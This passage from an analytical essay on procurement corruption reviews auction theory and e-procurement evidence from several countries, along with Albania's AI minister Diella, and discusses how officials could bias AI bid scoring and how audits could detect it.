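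The deposit stops the buyer from planting fake bids. Suppose the buyer commits to fake bids with scores of 25, 30, 35 and 45 before it has seen anyone's score. When A reveals a score of 40, the buyer would like to reveal the first three fakes, so that A has to match 35, and hide the fourth, which would beat A. Revealing the three saves the buyer 15, but hiding the fourth forfeits a deposit. If the deposit is 20, the buyer loses 5 overall. It can't avoid this by planting only low fakes, because it doesn't yet know A's score. If A had revealed 28, the buyer would have had to hide the fakes at 30, 35 and 45.

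This works if nobody can break the cryptography, bidders' values follow fairly ordinary patterns, and all bidders see the same messages. If bidders can communicate only through the auctioneer, it can alter the messages it passes on. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) removes this risk by letting any bidder post messages that all the others can read. A public log of bids would serve the same purpose in procurement.

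An auction log cannot show what happened before the auction. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who secretly makes a deal with one bidder beforehand. Bidders can verify a public announcement, but they may be unable to verify that the seller has not already contacted someone. Even the first-price auction may not be credible when sellers can make such deals.

The theory also concerns a buyer that misstates bids, and a bid in these models is a number. In a scoring auction, the evaluator first has to turn a proposal into a number, so a log can record every score perfectly even when the scores are false. To reduce this risk, an agency can have its evaluators finalise the quality scores before anyone opens the prices, because an official who knows the prices knows exactly how many points a favoured firm needs. When a model does the scoring, the agency can publish a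 commitment to the model's version, the prompt and the rubric before bids arrive, then reveal all three after the award. Revealing the details earlier would let vendors tune their proposals to the model and, as in Japan, might help a cartel check on its members.

The log also has to include every run. A model's scores vary between readings, so an official who can rerun the scoring and keep a favoured vendor's best result can manipulate the outcome without changing the prompt. The best of ten readings is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If one standard deviation adds 5 points to the score, the official gains about 7.7 points, more than the 6.7 at which B began to win contracts from A. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and average them.

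### Roads in India and Indonesia

Before e-procurement, contractors in many countries had to collect tender documents and submit their bids in person at a government office. Officials could refuse to give outsiders the documents, and local firms could see who came to the office. Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016), in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, studied what happened when governments let contractors get the documents and submit bids online.

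Researchers collected records of public works in India and Indonesia, where regions adopted e-procurement at different times. This let them compare changes in regions that had just adopted it with changes in regions that had not yet done so. They found no evidence that the government paid lower prices. But quality improved after the switch, according to *The impact of electronic procurement of public works contracts*, a summary from the study's funder, IGC. Rural roads in India, which independent inspectors grade, got better, and contractors in Indonesia finished with fewer delays.

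The bidding records suggest a reason. After the change, winners were more likely to come from outside the region where the work took place, and the contractors that entered seem to have been better. Under the old system, restricted competition may therefore have led to worse roads rather than higher prices. The Turin reform, which seems to have worsened performance, changed how the authority ranked bids, whereas the reforms in India and Indonesia changed who could bid.

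The comparison assumes that regions adopting early would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest. But a reformer in charge of one region might have moved bidding online and inspected roads more carefully in the same year, and the platform's estimated effect would then include the effect of the inspections. The contracts also went mainly to the lowest qualified bidder, so the results show that online bidding can bring in better firms, but not that it makes firms more truthful about quality.

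### South Korea and Ukraine

South Korea's national platform, which opened in 2002, checks some of what vendors say. A firm registers once, and the platform uses other agencies' databases to confirm facts such as its business registration, tax payments and licences. Vendors no longer supply the evidence for these facts, so they can't forge it, and a tax office's record is hard to alter from outside. The procurement service has put the savings in transaction costs at about $8 billion a year, but this is an official estimate, mostly of paperwork and time. Because all public buyers joined one national system, researchers have no obvious comparison group for testing its effects.

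The database check verifies that a firm is eligible but doesn't assess how good its product will be. In 2013 South Korean prosecutors also accused a group of hackers and builders of rigging bids on the platform by planting malware on the computers of officials and rival bidders to exploit the secret reference prices that decided who won.

Ukraine relied more on openness. Its platform, ProZorro, became compulsory for public buyers in 2016. Bidders compete in a three-round online auction, and afterwards anyone can read the bids and documents, including the losers'. The software is open source, and private marketplaces connect to a central public database, so no single office holds the only copy of a bid. Late in 2016 Transparency International's Ukrainian branch opened DoZorro, a companion site where suppliers and citizens can comment on a tender. Volunteers and civic groups follow up suspicious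 cases with the buyer or the authorities.

Officials have reported large savings, measured as the gap between the buyer's own estimate and the final price. This is a weak measure because a buyer can create savings on paper by setting a generous estimate. In a 2019 study for the Center for Global Development, Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder compared competitive contracts before and after the reform and found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and faster contracting. This support is modest because they had no comparable country without the reform.

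Citizen monitors raise the chance of detection, *p*, without taking up the time of the buyer's engineers. But they see only documents, and most quality problems do not appear there. A volunteer can notice that an agency disqualified the three cheapest firms over a missing stamp, but could not tell from the documents that a payslip error rate was false. The monitors are therefore probably a better check on officials than on vendors.

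### Rules or discretion

If officials can take bribes to favor a vendor, a government might want to remove their discretion entirely. Rules that require an open auction and a fixed formula shrink *m*, but they also keep honest officials from using what they know, such as which low bidder abandoned its last job. Rejecting implausibly low bids, as engineers did in Turin, also requires discretion.

Auriol (2004), in *The Cost of Corruption in Procurement and Public Purchase*, argues that how much discretion officials should have depends on the size of the purchase. Officials should buy small items freely and large ones through competitive bidding. For purchases in between, they should keep some say over how to award the contract, which leaves room for corruption. Auriol distinguishes capture, where a firm pays the official to shield it from competition, from extortion, where the official demands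 money from a firm for treating it fairly. Extortion distorts the outcome less, because the right firm may still win. So where officials are more corruptible, Auriol recommends changing the kind of discretion they have instead of taking it away.

In *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman, Pinotti and Vannutelli tested the worry in Italy, using confidential police data on which firms and officials were under investigation for corruption. During the 2010s, Italy let officials use discretionary procedures, in which they invite the bidders themselves, for much larger contracts. By comparing contracts on either side of the value thresholds, they found that the expansion only minimally increased wins by suspect firms. Corruption was associated with a narrower set of discretionary auctions, those that had fewer bidders than the law required and those that scored quality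 instead of going to the lowest price.

That second exception matters for any buyer that wants to reward quality. Burguet and Che would predict it, since an auction decided on price alone gives a bribed official no quality score to exaggerate. The data cover only firms that investigators had noticed, so a well-hidden scheme would count as clean.

The strongest evidence for giving procurement officers discretion is an experiment with 600 of them in 26 districts of Punjab, Pakistan, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021). Normally a government accountant had to approve each payment and could keep asking for more documents. A randomly chosen group of officers got more authority, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accountant could demand. Those officers paid 9 percent less for goods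 of the same quality.

The gain was largest where accountants tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Vendors that expect to wait months for payment presumably charge more. Another group of officers received bonuses for buying well, but the bonuses had little effect except where accountants approved payments promptly. So the accountants caused a large part of the problem they were supposed to prevent, much as Chile's audit checklists pushed officials away from auctions.

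The Pakistani officers bought standard items such as stationery, so the researchers could compare the same item across offices, and sellers had little room to lie about it. Vendors can exaggerate far more about a staffing plan or a software system, and officials can overlook far more, so the result probably supports giving officials discretion over small, simple purchases, as Auriol's theory does. Italy's data suggest limiting discretion over larger ones, particularly where one official both picks the bidders and scores them.

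Software could reduce the cost of rules without loosening them. A program that checks an invoice against a fixed list and returns a result within a minute would remove most of the delay that cost Punjab money. A model told to look for problems in general could instead add delay by requiring one more document each time, as the accountants did.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in presenting AI as a cure for corrupt officials. In January 2025 its National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella. AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the chatbot the title of minister and said it would take over public tenders. Opposition members of parliament disrupted Diella's presentation until the speaker suspended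 the session.

In practice, Diella's role was narrower. Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a New York Times article from January 2026, described a system that helped citizens apply for documents and appointments online and would "soon" summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. The online applications may themselves have ended some petty bribes. By August the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

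Meanwhile, prosecutors accused the people who ran the agency of rigging its own tenders. The case covers 19 procurement procedures worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that officials fixed the winners in advance, inflated the contract values and steered the money to companies linked to two businessmen. They also allege the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. In one instance, they suspect the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur who had challenged more than a dozen awards.

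Prosecutors first acted in December 2025, when a court placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest and the operation led to measures against eight people in all, Tirana Times reported. Police arrested the last fugitive on 26 August 2026. According to IntelliNews, nobody in the case had been indicted as of that month, and the tender for developing Diella was not among the suspect ones. The former director, still under investigation, appeared before prosecutors again on 6 October. *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) lists the accusations as unequal treatment of bidders and membership of a structured criminal group. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

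The government has continued its procurement reforms. On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised system for public purchasing, which will use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents, according to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Diella is to keep a virtual file on each firm so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes one-click access to more than 40 official registers, which resembles South Korea's approach. Work on the system has only just begun. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

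Officials have given conflicting dates for the start of AI in procurement. The government Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target as autumn of next year, while Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported in October that it would start this autumn. Procurement run entirely by AI is still an aim, as 24 Orë's *Rama* reported in November. Diella has apparently not yet judged any tenders, so its effect on them is unknown.

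The alleged scheme would have worked even if Diella had scored every bid correctly. The model would have ranked only the bids that were submitted, and the alleged threats could have deterred competitors from bidding. The agency under investigation also controlled the servers, prompts and records the model would depend on.

### Who writes the criteria, the prompt and the data

When a program scores bids by applying a published formula to recorded inputs, officials can't add points after the bids arrive. An AI evaluator has no use for a bribe either, so a vendor that wants to buy points has to find a person who can change what the evaluator does, such as whoever wrote the criteria. Burguet and Che note that one method found in Operation Ill Wind, the American defence investigation of the 1980s, was to add a few lines to the requirements that only one company's equipment could meet. Software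 scoring those bids would have applied the added lines exactly as written, and so favoured that company.

Rigged criteria can leave statistical traces. In procurement records that Qianmiao Chen studied, more than two thirds of contests had only three bidders, the legal minimum. The winner often scored far above the rest, and the gaps were largest in the three-bidder contests. This pattern is consistent with a rule written for one firm, with two others present to make the auction valid, but a market with one outstanding supplier would produce it too.

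A prompt is a more flexible way to favour a firm than a list of requirements, because a reasonable-sounding sentence can change the scores. For example, an instruction to give credit for familiarity with the agency's existing systems raises the incumbent's score on every criterion where the model finds it relevant. Bribing an engineer can also affect every award the model makes, rather than the single award a bribed human evaluator would change. If a sentence is worth $10,000 to a vendor in each contract and the model scores 1,000 contracts a year, the vendor could pay the engineer millions of dollars and still come out ahead.

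Agencies can check an AI buyer for favouritism by having someone outside the purchasing office rescore a sample of past bids, swapping the vendors' names or removing one sentence of the prompt at a time, to see which vendors' scores change. This takes less work than re-evaluating bids by hand, but it requires an archive of bids and prompts that the purchasing office cannot edit. It would catch favouritism toward a named firm more easily than toward a trait that only one firm has.

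The third point of entry for corruption is the data. Kazakhstan's portal worked as intended, giving contractors credit for recorded experience, but Orda.kz's *The Kerbulak Experience* describes how some firms faked the records. They invented a construction project, printed false completion certificates and registered the papers on the portal. When the government tightened the rules in 2024 to require proof of real experience, a group of former civil servants found a new way to fake it, and dozens of firms won tenders with false documents.

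An official needs to confirm a false record on such a portal only once, because every later evaluator, human or AI, treats the record as fact. A buyer therefore needs to know who can write to each database its evaluator reads, and to audit a sample of entries at the source, for instance by visiting the building that a completion certificate describes.
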